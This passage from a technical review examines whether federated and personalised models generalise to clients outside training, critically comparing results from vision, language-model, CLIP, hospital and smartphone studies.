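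When each client held one domain, the three training clients covered only three of the six domains. When each held two, they covered more, and every method did 0.4 to 3.3 points better on unseen clients. In the main experiment, where all six clients trained, pFedBayesPT's accuracy instead fell slightly, from 92.33% to 91.62%, as each client's data became more mixed and harder to specialise to.

The gains for new clients are uncertain because there were only three of them and the domains differ greatly in difficulty. When each client held one domain, pFedBayesPT scored 68.85% on the worst of the six participating clients, which implies an average of about 97% on the other five. Including that domain among three clients would lower their average by about nine points.

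### Passing a cluster's adapter to a newcomer

Peng and colleagues come closer than earlier studies to testing cluster models directly. The server groups clients by comparing the matrices $B$ of their adapters. A new client trains briefly, joins the cluster whose matrix is most like its own, and receives the global and cluster adapters. It then trains a private adapter for five passes over its data. They held out 20% of the clients, from 100 on CIFAR-100 and 90 on DomainNet. The CIFAR-100 clients mostly held data from one or two groups of related classes.

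| Adapters in use | CIFAR-100, participating | CIFAR-100, unseen | DomainNet, participating | DomainNet, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 66.3 | – | 81.5 | – |
| Global and cluster | 88.9 | 81.1 | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Global, cluster and private | 93.4 | 85.9 | 87.7 | 86.1 |

On DomainNet, newcomers using an existing cluster's adapter scored within 1.5 points of the participating clients before any private training, which is good evidence that the cluster adapters work for similar clients outside the federation. On CIFAR-100 the difference was about eight points, but the paper lists different label-mix settings for the two groups of clients (3 and 0.3). Unless this is a misprint, the two groups' results aren't comparable. The main results also omit newcomers' performance with the global adapter alone or with another cluster's adapter, so the gain from choosing the right cluster is unknown.

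On DomainNet, new clients scored 66.5% when they tuned an adapter alone and 86.1% with the borrowed adapters. Participating clients that tuned alone reached 75.5%. Participation should make no difference to clients that train alone, so the nine-point gap between the two groups probably arises because the new clients trained for only five passes. For the same reason, the 20-point benefit of federation is likely overstated.

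### Language models

With language models, a single shared adapter often does worse than local training. In a multiple-choice test in *FLAME* (2026), where each client had 600 examples, methods with one global adapter scored 4.9 to 17.2 points below local training. Three methods with private components beat local training by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, and FLAME, which lets clients share selectively, beat it by 2.4. Even with private components, some clients may do worse than if they had tuned alone, according to *FedALT* (2025).

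Talasso, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Centric Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, tested each adapter on its client's own task and on all the federation's tasks. Eight clients each fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a language model with one billion weights, on 600 examples. Two clients worked on each of four tasks: detecting paraphrases, turning structured data into text, summarising dialogues, and summarising news. The score, ROUGE-1, measures the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer, from 0 to 1.

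| Adapter | Own task | All four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Local training | 0.553 | 0.255 |
| One per cluster | 0.561 | 0.252 |
| One global adapter | 0.546 | 0.570 |
| Global and private (FedDPA) | 0.556 | 0.461 |
| One per task, chosen for each input (FedRouter) | 0.561 | 0.583 |

The specialised adapters gained at most 0.015 over the global one on their own task and lost more than 0.3 on the full set. Even that small gain is doubtful, because the global adapter's two scores differ by 0.024. They should be about equal, since each task has the same number of clients.

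FedRouter avoids the trade-off by choosing an adapter for each input. It compares the input's embedding, computed by the original model, with the centre of each task's training data. The paper reports an improvement of up to 136% on the full set, but this is relative to the weakest method, and FedRouter's lead over the plain global adapter is 0.013. The tasks were easy to tell apart, and when each client had one or two of them, the clustering assigned every test example to the right task. All four tasks came from participating clients, so the test doesn't cover a new client with a new task.

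Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *FedP2EFT*, tested new clients by dividing news articles in 16 languages, most of them African, among 320 clients and training on only half of the clients. The participating clients first fine-tuned a multilingual model together. They then trained a small network that uses statistics of a client's data to set the LoRA capacity of each layer. Each client, old or new, trains its own adapter with those settings.

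At a rank of 16, ordinary LoRA had an average accuracy across the 16 languages of 78.3% for participating clients and 76.4% for unseen ones. With the learned shared settings, both groups averaged 80.9%. For unseen clients, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 68.9% in Tigrinya but fell from 90.9% to 88.3% in English. These settings seem to help most where the starting model is weak.

These newcomers wrote in the same languages as the participating clients. In a second test with 38 real annotators, eight of them unseen, the method did better than its competitors in most cases but fell short on Russian, which no participating client had used. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any similar language in training.

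### Unseen domains and unseen classes

Some models can also classify images into categories that no client had. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, turns an image and phrases such as "a photo of a dog" into vectors and picks the class whose phrase vector is closest to the image vector. Clients usually train a prompt that the model combines with the class names, and the model can then combine the same prompt with new names.

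*Federated Joint Learning for Domain and Class Generalization* (2026) tests its method, FedDCG, on new classes and new domains together. FedDCG groups clients by domain, and each group trains a network that generates prompts from class names. At test time, it weights each group's predictions by how similar the image is to that group's domain. In each run, 18 clients trained on three of a dataset's four styles, with 10 classes per client for Office-Home and 20 for MiniDomainNet, a smaller version of DomainNet. The test images came from ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of objects, and ImageNet-A, which contains photos that classifiers often get wrong. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four choices of styles.

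| Training data | Test data | One shared prompt (FedCoOp) | DiPrompT | FedDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | ImageNet-R | 61.38 | 67.45 | 70.30 |
| Office-Home | ImageNet-A | 39.36 | 43.67 | 45.11 |
| MiniDomainNet | ImageNet-R | 63.44 | 66.03 | 67.23 |
| MiniDomainNet | ImageNet-A | 53.60 | 56.67 | 57.86 |

FedDCG scored 1.2 to 2.9 points higher than DiPrompT, which also separates general from domain-specific prompts. With half the training data, the lead shrank to between 0.3 and 1.0 points in the three averages that can be compared.

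Halving the Office-Home data also cut FedDCG's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 70.30% to 48.17%, while its accuracy on ImageNet-A rose slightly. The comparison omits CLIP's accuracy before fine-tuning, which does not depend on the amount of client data, so readers cannot tell whether training on the full data improved CLIP or training on half of it made CLIP worse.

### The un-tuned model as a baseline

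An "unseen" domain or class is absent from the training clients' data but may have appeared in pre-training. CLIP's 400 million captioned images probably include many drawings and most everyday objects. A high score on unseen data may therefore show only that federated training preserved abilities the model gained in pre-training.

*pFedMMA* (2025) includes the un-tuned model in its comparison, and the results show how much this baseline matters. PromptFL trains one shared CLIP prompt with FedAvg. The table gives accuracy in percent on clients' own classes and on classes that no client had.

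| Dataset | Own classes, un-tuned | Own classes, PromptFL | New classes, un-tuned | New classes, PromptFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven datasets | 76.4 | 88.9 | 81.2 | 75.4 |
| Flowers | 67.9 | 97.4 | 76.9 | 63.6 |
| Textures | 54.3 | 80.2 | 59.2 | 45.3 |

Federated training made CLIP much better on the clients' own classes but worse on new ones. The drop is visible only in comparison with the un-tuned scores, since 75.4% on new classes would otherwise look like successful generalisation. The combined score, a harmonic mean, does not show the drop because it is higher for PromptFL (83.1) than for un-tuned CLIP (78.0).

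Prasad and Pant (2026), in *Replication Study*, re-evaluated FedTPG, which trains a network to generate prompts from class names. Across six datasets, it scored 74.58% on classes seen in training and 76.00% on new ones, which they take as evidence that it generalises. On flowers, FedTPG scored 6.7 points higher on new classes than on seen ones. But in *pFedMMA*, un-tuned CLIP also scored 7.7 points higher on the new flowers, so those classes are easier for CLIP even without tuning. If both studies divided the classes in the same way, FedTPG improved on un-tuned CLIP by about 1.4 points on new flowers and 1.3 on new textures, a modest gain.

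*BLEND* (Abdisarabshali, Nadimi et al., 2026) also compares against un-tuned CLIP, on ten datasets. Shared adapters improved accuracy on new classes, but using a private adapter for the final image representation lowered it significantly. The method combines the shared and private representations. *FedMVP* (2025) also tests un-tuned CLIP on new classes, domains and datasets.

All three of these studies hold out kinds of data. The three that hold out clients (pFedBayesPT, HiLoRA and FedP2EFT) don't report results for an un-tuned model. An ordinary vision transformer needs a classification head before it can predict classes, so the equivalent baseline would be to have a new client train a head on the frozen network with its own data. HiLoRA's local training comes close to this.

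Familiar test data can also be too easy to show differences between methods. In *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025), most methods scored 100% on Caltech, a set of object photos, when it served as the unseen domain.

Peng and colleagues' results by domain suggest that federation helps more where pre-training helps less. Their network was pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, which consists mostly of photos. On DomainNet's photos, participating clients reached 95.4% accuracy by tuning alone and 98.9% with HiLoRA. The gains were larger on clip art, from 71.6% to 92.1%, and on infographics, from 42.8% to 62.4%.

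## Evidence from hospital networks and phones

Tests on hospitals and phones should be especially informative, because researchers developed federated learning for clients like these. In most clinical studies, however, researchers had all the records in one place and simulated the federation. Several clinical studies also use "generalisability" to describe results at hospitals that helped to train the model.

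### Hospitals that helped to train the model

*Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients* (Flores, Dayan and colleagues, 2021) describes a model called EXAM, which 20 institutions on five continents trained in 2020. They trained it in a real federation rather than a simulation on pooled records. EXAM used a chest X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results to predict how much oxygen a COVID-19 patient would need 24 and 72 hours after arriving at the emergency department.

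The federated model reached an AUC of more than 0.92, averaged over three levels of oxygen treatment, where guessing would score 0.5. For the 24-hour predictions, the researchers report a 16% improvement over local training in own-data score and a 38% improvement in "generalisability", which is the pooled score on the test patients of all 20 sites. Neither figure measures performance at an unseen hospital.

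If the percentages are relative and the global model scored 0.92 in both comparisons, the local models averaged about 0.79 on their own hospitals' patients and 0.67 on patients from all sites. The 38% gain is then larger than the 16% gain only because the local models did worse on other hospitals' patients. For a hospital that uses the model only on its own patients, the relevant gain is 16%.

*Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth and Zhong, 2021) is the final version of the study. According to its supplement, the sites contributed between 24 and 2,994 cases. The five largest sites held 70% of the total, while eight sites had fewer than 250 cases each. Six sites had no patients who tested negative, so local training was bound to do badly there, which accounts for part of the average gain.

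*Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) shows more precisely who gains. It used 22 routine measurements from 17,022 patients at 21 Brazilian hospitals to predict which patients would die. The paper does not make clear whether training ran inside the hospitals or on the researchers' copy of the data. Every hospital took part in training, and the researchers compared the federated and local models on the same held-out fifth of each hospital's patients.

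Federation raised the average AUC by 0.002 for logistic regression, 0.060 for a small neural network and 0.053 for a random forest. The clear gains were mostly at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. At the two largest hospitals, logistic regression and the neural network did slightly better when trained locally, which fits the theory that local training works better once a client has enough data. One hospital's AUC fell by 0.088 when it used the federated neural network, and for most hospitals the 95% confidence interval for the gain included zero.

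The smallest hospital had the largest gain reported for the random forest, 0.368, with an interval from 0.091 to 0.631. It had only 86 patients, so its test set contained about 17. It accounts for a third of the total gain across all 21 hospitals, and without it the average gain would be 0.037 instead of 0.053.

Its result is still relevant to unseen clients. For the random forest, each hospital grew trees in proportion to its number of patients, and the server combined them into a forest of 550. The smallest hospital's share comes to about three trees, so it was almost an unseen client, yet the forest did much better there than the hospital's own model.

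Two University of Florida hospitals, in Gainesville and Jacksonville, provide a clearer comparison of local and shared models. Ren, Park and colleagues (2025) studied 108,486 operations there in *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications*. They had both hospitals' records, so the federation was in effect a simulation on real data. They trained on earlier operations and tested on later ones, which is closer to actual use than a random split. The table gives AUCs for predicting, before surgery, which patients would need more than 48 hours of intensive care.

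| Model trained on | Gainesville patients | Jacksonville patients |
|---|---|---|
| Gainesville alone | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Jacksonville alone | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Both, federated | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Both, pooled | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that the federated model generalises well, because it did about as well as the better local model at each hospital. But both hospitals had helped train it. In the table, only the two local models were tested on an unseen hospital, and they lost 0.08 and 0.10. For this prediction, federation produced a single model that worked at both hospitals, but it gave neither a better model for its own patients. Gainesville's own model matched the federated one, and Jacksonville's was 0.02 better.

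One of the larger drops was for intensive-care stays. For sepsis, the Gainesville model scored 0.87 at both hospitals. For wound complications, it scored 0.70 on Jacksonville's patients, compared with 0.68 for Jacksonville's own model and 0.71 for the federated model.

Much of the drop for intensive-care stays seems to come from differences in record-keeping. The code for the planned operation was missing for 5% of training cases in Gainesville and 36% in Jacksonville. It is an important input because complex operations usually need longer monitoring. Ren and colleagues found that the code was missing for 38% to 53% of the Jacksonville patients whose predictions the federated model had corrected. The Gainesville model had evidently learned to rely on a code that Jacksonville often didn't record.

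Jacksonville also had less influence on the shared model because it had fewer patients. When the researchers reduced Gainesville's data to the same size, Jacksonville's AUC for intensive-care stays rose from 0.87 to 0.89, but Gainesville's results fell markedly. The researchers suggest, but did not test, fine-tuning the shared model at each hospital instead.

### Hospitals kept out of training

The final EXAM study includes hospitals that took no part in training. At the largest of these, Dayan and colleagues report that the model flagged 95% of the patients who were mechanically ventilated or died within 24 hours (sensitivity 0.950) and left 88% of the others unflagged (specificity 0.882). This is better evidence about performance at new hospitals than the 38% figure, but measuring the participation gap would also require matching figures for participating hospitals.

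In a smaller study, *Federated deep learning for detecting COVID-19 lung abnormalities in CT*, three hospitals in Hong Kong trained a model to find signs of the disease in lung scans. The researchers tested it on four outside datasets from mainland China and Germany and report that it generalised well. With 132 patients across all seven centres, about 19 per centre, the study could show that the approach was feasible but could not precisely measure any gap in performance between the training hospitals and the outside ones.

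A larger test used data from children's visits to primary care facilities in Tanzania and Rwanda. In *Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings*, Trottet, Doenz and colleagues (2026) simulated a federation of 30 facilities and held out 18 others. The task was to predict eight diagnoses, such as malaria and pneumonia, from 30 variables.

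FedMoDN is a method for facilities that record different variables. Each variable has its own small network, which updates a running summary of the patient, and each diagnosis has a network that takes the summary and outputs a probability. A facility that doesn't measure haemoglobin skips the haemoglobin network. The server averages each small network over the facilities that trained it, weighting them equally. A new facility can use the model with whichever of these variables it collects.

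Trottet and colleagues scored the models by AUPRC, which summarises what share of the patients a model flags have the diagnosis, as it flags more patients. At the 18 outside facilities, FedMoDN scored 0.80 and an ordinary federated network 0.77, and both beat the model trained on pooled data. At the 30 participating facilities, FedMoDN only matched the pooled model. The researchers suspect that the pooled model fitted the larger facilities too closely, whereas the federated models gave every facility the same weight. The score also counts facilities equally, so the federated training was closer to what the test measured.

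The study provides limited evidence about other newcomers because all the facilities used the same decision-support software. That software also produced the diagnoses the model had to predict, so the same symptoms led to the same label everywhere. The researchers compared their model with a simple decision tree and concluded that the software's built-in rules were not the main reason for its performance, but real hospitals would still differ more in how they diagnose.

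The training facilities were also chosen for being small, with at most 500 patients each, while the remaining 62 must average well over a thousand visits. The outside facilities were therefore probably larger, as well as unseen in training. The significance tests compare five training runs, so they show that the difference persists when the models are retrained, but not that it would hold at another 18 facilities.

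### Does success at participating hospitals carry over?

*FL-MedSegBench* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a medical imaging benchmark that can be used to test whether methods that suit participating hospitals also suit new ones. It groups 27 public datasets into nine tasks where a model outlines a structure such as a blood vessel or a tumour. Each client is a dataset from a different hospital, group of hospitals or scanner, so the differences between clients are real even though the federation is simulated. The Dice score measures how well the model's outline overlaps the expert's, from 0 to 100.

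The researchers ran eight methods for training a global model and five for making client models. FedBN, in which each client keeps its own normalisation layers, did best overall on the participating clients. Its average was 2.7 points higher than FedAvg's for vessels in the retina, 3.9 for polyps in the bowel and 7.6 for tissue slides from three scanners. However, FedAvg beat all five client-model methods on prostate scans, and local training beat every federated method on images of glands in the eyelid, where there were only two clients.

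A global model can perform badly for an unusual hospital. In the polyp task, one client's images came from a swallowed capsule with a camera. Local training scored 71.6 on that client, compared with 49.7 for FedAvg and 60.2 for FedBN. Ditto, which gives each client a full private model, scored 68.1.

Zhu and colleagues then tested only seven of the global methods, without fine-tuning, on five datasets not used in training. They did not test FedBN, the benchmark's best method for participating hospitals, so the benchmark has no score for it at new hospitals. In the pFL-Bench tests, FedBN had performed very poorly on new clients without fine-tuning.

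They conclude that methods which do well on participating clients also tend to do well on unseen ones, but they argue this mainly from the results of one method, FedLWS, which shrinks the averaged weights by a different factor in each layer. As a fuller check, the last column of the table uses their scores for all seven methods to give the rank correlation between average scores on participating clients and scores on the unseen dataset. The correlation is 1 if both sets of scores rank the methods in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

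| Unseen dataset | FedAvg, participating | FedAvg, unseen | FedLWS, participating | FedLWS, unseen | Rank correlation, seven methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA (retina) | 73.0 | 63.4 | 75.3 | 66.4 | 0.89 |
| IOSTAR (retina) | 73.0 | 64.0 | 75.3 | 72.4 | 0.89 |
| MSD (prostate) | 84.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 | 84.3 | 0.26 |
| Kvasir-SEG (polyps) | 74.4 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 20.7 | 0.75 |
| BUS (breast) | 80.6 | 74.4 | 77.8 | 74.2 | −0.04 |

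The claim holds well for the retina task and fairly well for the polyp task, but not for the other two. On the breast scans, all seven methods scored within about one point of each other on the unseen data, so their ranking means little.

The polyp result also shows that ranking methods can hide how far apart they are. FedLWS was last on participating clients, but only 0.2 points behind the next method. On the unseen dataset it was more than 50 points behind. Nobody would have expected such a large failure from the participating clients' scores, which is a good reason to test a model on at least one outside hospital before sending it to others.

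FedAvg lost between 1.9 and 9.6 points on the unseen datasets, while the gaps on the handwriting and text tasks in Yuan and colleagues' tests were less than one point. The two gaps are not quite comparable, because an outside medical dataset may also be harder, or its experts may draw outlines differently. But a hospital that joins later faces the same problems, so the larger losses are probably a better guide for hospitals than the handwriting results.

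### Artificial clinics and a contradictory result

FL-Net is a software platform for running federated studies across hospitals. In *Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net*, Süwer, Klemm and colleagues (2026) tested it by training a small neural network to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They used a public collection of 101,766 stays in 130 US hospitals, but split the file into 130 consecutive slices of equal size instead of dividing it by hospital. They treated each slice as a clinic and ran all the clinics on one server.

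With 25 clinics, the average AUC on participating clinics' held-out patients rose from 0.542 with local training to 0.615 with federation. On the unseen clinics, the federated model had an AUC of 0.549, compared with 0.651 for a model trained on pooled data, according to the supplement. This suggests that federation helped the participating clinics but brought little of that benefit to the unseen ones.

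The main text contradicts the second comparison, as its federated model beats the pooled one on unseen clinics at 5, 10, 25 and 33 participants. At 10 participants, the federated and pooled models score 0.603 and 0.555 in the main text, but 0.543 and 0.654 in the supplement.

A possible explanation is that the supplement's pooled scores all come from models trained on the full training data. The scores stay between 0.651 and 0.663 whether the federation has three clinics or 50, and a model trained on about 1,900 stays is unlikely to match one trained on 31,000. In that case, part of the supplement's difference would reflect the amount of data. This wouldn't explain why the federated scores also differ, so the figures for unseen clinics are best treated as unresolved.

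The training procedure may also have put federation at a disadvantage. Each clinic had about 626 training examples in batches of 10, so it took about 63 steps per round, or 630 over the ten rounds. Ten passes over the pooled data of 25 clinics take more than 15,000 steps. Süwer and colleagues describe the two as having the same number of iterations, but the pooled model took about 25 times as many steps as each clinic did.

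AUC also misses errors in the predicted probabilities, because it measures only how well a model ranks patients. With three clinics, federation raised AUC from 0.588 to 0.629 but worsened the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, from 0.159 to 0.264. About 11% of patients in the unseen clinics returned within 30 days, and giving every patient an 11% risk would score about 0.10 there. If the participating clinics had similar rates, the federated model's probabilities were much worse than a constant guess, although it ranked patients a little better than local models did. A hospital that acts on a fixed risk threshold would need to recalibrate the model.

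### Why the clinical results disagree

The studies used the same word for different tests, as the table shows.

| Study | Federation | Did the test hospitals help to train? | Test of generalisability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flores and colleagues | Real, 20 sites | Yes | Global and local models on all sites' patients |
| Dayan and colleagues | The same 20 sites | No, at the independent sites | Predictions at outside hospitals |
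| Wichmann and colleagues | 21 hospitals, place of training unclear | Yes | None on other hospitals' patients |
| Ren and colleagues | Simulated, two real hospitals | Yes | Each model on both hospitals' patients |
| Trottet and colleagues | Simulated, 30 real facilities | No | 18 other facilities |
| Zhu and colleagues | Simulated, public datasets | No | Five outside datasets |
| Süwer and colleagues | Simulated, artificial clinics | No | 26 further slices of the same file |

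Differences in record-keeping strongly affect how well a model works at new sites. The Tanzanian and Rwandan facilities used the same software, and the federated models did well at new facilities. The two Florida hospitals belong to the same university, but a gap in one data field weakened a model moved from one to the other. The EXAM model was designed to exclude inputs that depend on local practice, such as reported symptoms and doctors' impressions, and to predict outcomes that are easy to verify. Those choices may have helped the model at outside hospitals as much as the training method did.

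Comparisons with pooled training depend heavily on how well each team trained the federated and pooled models. Trottet and colleagues tuned every model by cross-validation, and their federated models outperformed the pooled ones at new facilities. Süwer and colleagues used one fixed network for ten rounds. When Ma and colleagues held out 14 western US hospitals, the pooled model beat FedAvg by nearly ten points. These three results don't establish whether federation itself helps or hurts performance at new hospitals, because the training procedures, tasks and scores all differ.

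Results also depend on how the unseen clients are chosen. When clients are slices of one file, the differences between them depend on how the file is ordered. If Süwer and colleagues' file is ordered roughly by date, their last clinics contain later patients, and the test measures change over time rather than differences between hospitals. Facilities chosen at random from one programme better represent the clients likely to join later, while a dataset from another country is closer to a new domain.

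None of the studies in the table trained cluster models and tested them on similar hospitals outside the federation. Trottet and colleagues suggest that facilities could be grouped by which variables drive their diagnoses, but did not train models for such groups. The clinical evidence on specialisation therefore concerns single hospitals, and it agrees fairly well with the simulations. In both, hospitals with few patients gain from shared training, while large or unusual ones may do better alone.

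### Testing personalised models on real phones

Phones allow a different kind of test, because a company can run it on the devices that will use the model. Google's researchers did this for next-word prediction on a smartphone keyboard, and Wang, Mathews and colleagues (2019) describe the method in *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization*.

1. A phone receives the global model and divides its stored text into a training part and a test part.
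2. It scores the global model on the test part.
3. It fine-tunes the model on the training part and scores the result on the same test part.
4. It sends the scores to the server, and the text stays on the phone.

The server can then measure how many phones gained, how many lost and by how much. In a population of tens of millions of users, a significant fraction benefited from a personalised model. This is early evidence that personalised models can help outside simulations, but it doesn't support giving one to every user.

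*Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik et al., 2021) describes a system Apple built for a similar purpose. Devices test personalised models locally, and Apple uses the results to tune the settings. The system also has a rule for accepting a personalised model, so a device can reject the result of its fine-tuning.

How well any such rule works depends on the amount of test data. Suppose a phone tests both models on 1,000 words. The personalised model is right and the global one wrong on 3.5% of them, and the reverse holds for 2.5%, so the true gain is one percentage point. The measured gain then has a standard error of

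$$\sqrt{\frac{0.035 + 0.025 - 0.01^2}{1000}} \approx 0.0077,$$

or about 0.8 points. A phone that accepts any measured improvement would accept this model about 90% of the time. It would also accept a model that was truly one point worse about 10% of the time. If the rule required a measured gain of at least one point, it would almost never accept the worse model, but it would reject the better one half the time. By the same arithmetic, about 10% of phones would appear to lose even if personalisation truly helped every phone by one point.

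An acceptance rule can also make gains look larger than they are. Suppose personalisation makes no difference on any phone, but the measured gains scatter around zero with a standard error of 0.8 points. About half the phones accept the new model, and their measured gain averages 0.6 points because the rule selects phones where the measurement error happened to be positive. The company therefore has to measure the benefit on other text, such as what people type the following week.

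Averages over many phones are much more reliable than a single phone's decision. If true gains vary between phones with a standard deviation of three points, the average over 100,000 phones has a standard error of about 0.01 points. A company can therefore use a large population to choose a good learning rate or acceptance margin, which no single phone could do.

### Live measurement and simulation

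Tests on phones in use cover the text people write, including names, slang and mixed languages. Many simulations instead use posts from a programming forum, which are a poor substitute. Phone tests also reach far more people than any public dataset and can follow them as their habits change.

The phones that report results may still be unrepresentative, for the same reasons as the phones that take part in training. Stored text also favours the model that was running when it was written, because people often tap the words that the keyboard suggests. A company can avoid this second bias by assigning phones to the two models at random and comparing how often people choose a suggestion in ordinary use.

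Random assignment could also measure the participation gap. If the company excluded a random share of eligible phones before training began, any later difference between the groups beyond chance would come from taking part. Without random assignment, the comparison could also reflect differences in owner, country or age of device between phones that helped to train the global model and phones that didn't. The gap would matter little for the average user, since most phones never help to train the model, but it would show how closely the model had fitted its participants.

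In a simulation, researchers can train on pooled data, vary how much clients differ, repeat runs with new random choices and inspect individual mistakes, which a live system usually doesn't allow. Researchers compared the real EXAM federation's model with locally trained models, whereas the simulated studies by Ren et al., Trottet et al. and Süwer et al. could also include a pooled model because their data were already in one place. Outsiders can also repeat experiments on public data, whereas they can't check a company's live figures.

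Live tests in hospitals have an additional difficulty. If a model warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and the staff prevent it, the records show a patient who stayed well, and the correct warning looks like a false alarm. Running the model silently, with its predictions recorded but hidden from staff, avoids this. Trottet and colleagues propose such a trial for FedMoDN. Süwer and colleagues are installing FL-Net at ten hospitals in nine countries, with records of about 800,000 patients, where differences between sites will no longer depend on how a researcher split a dataset.
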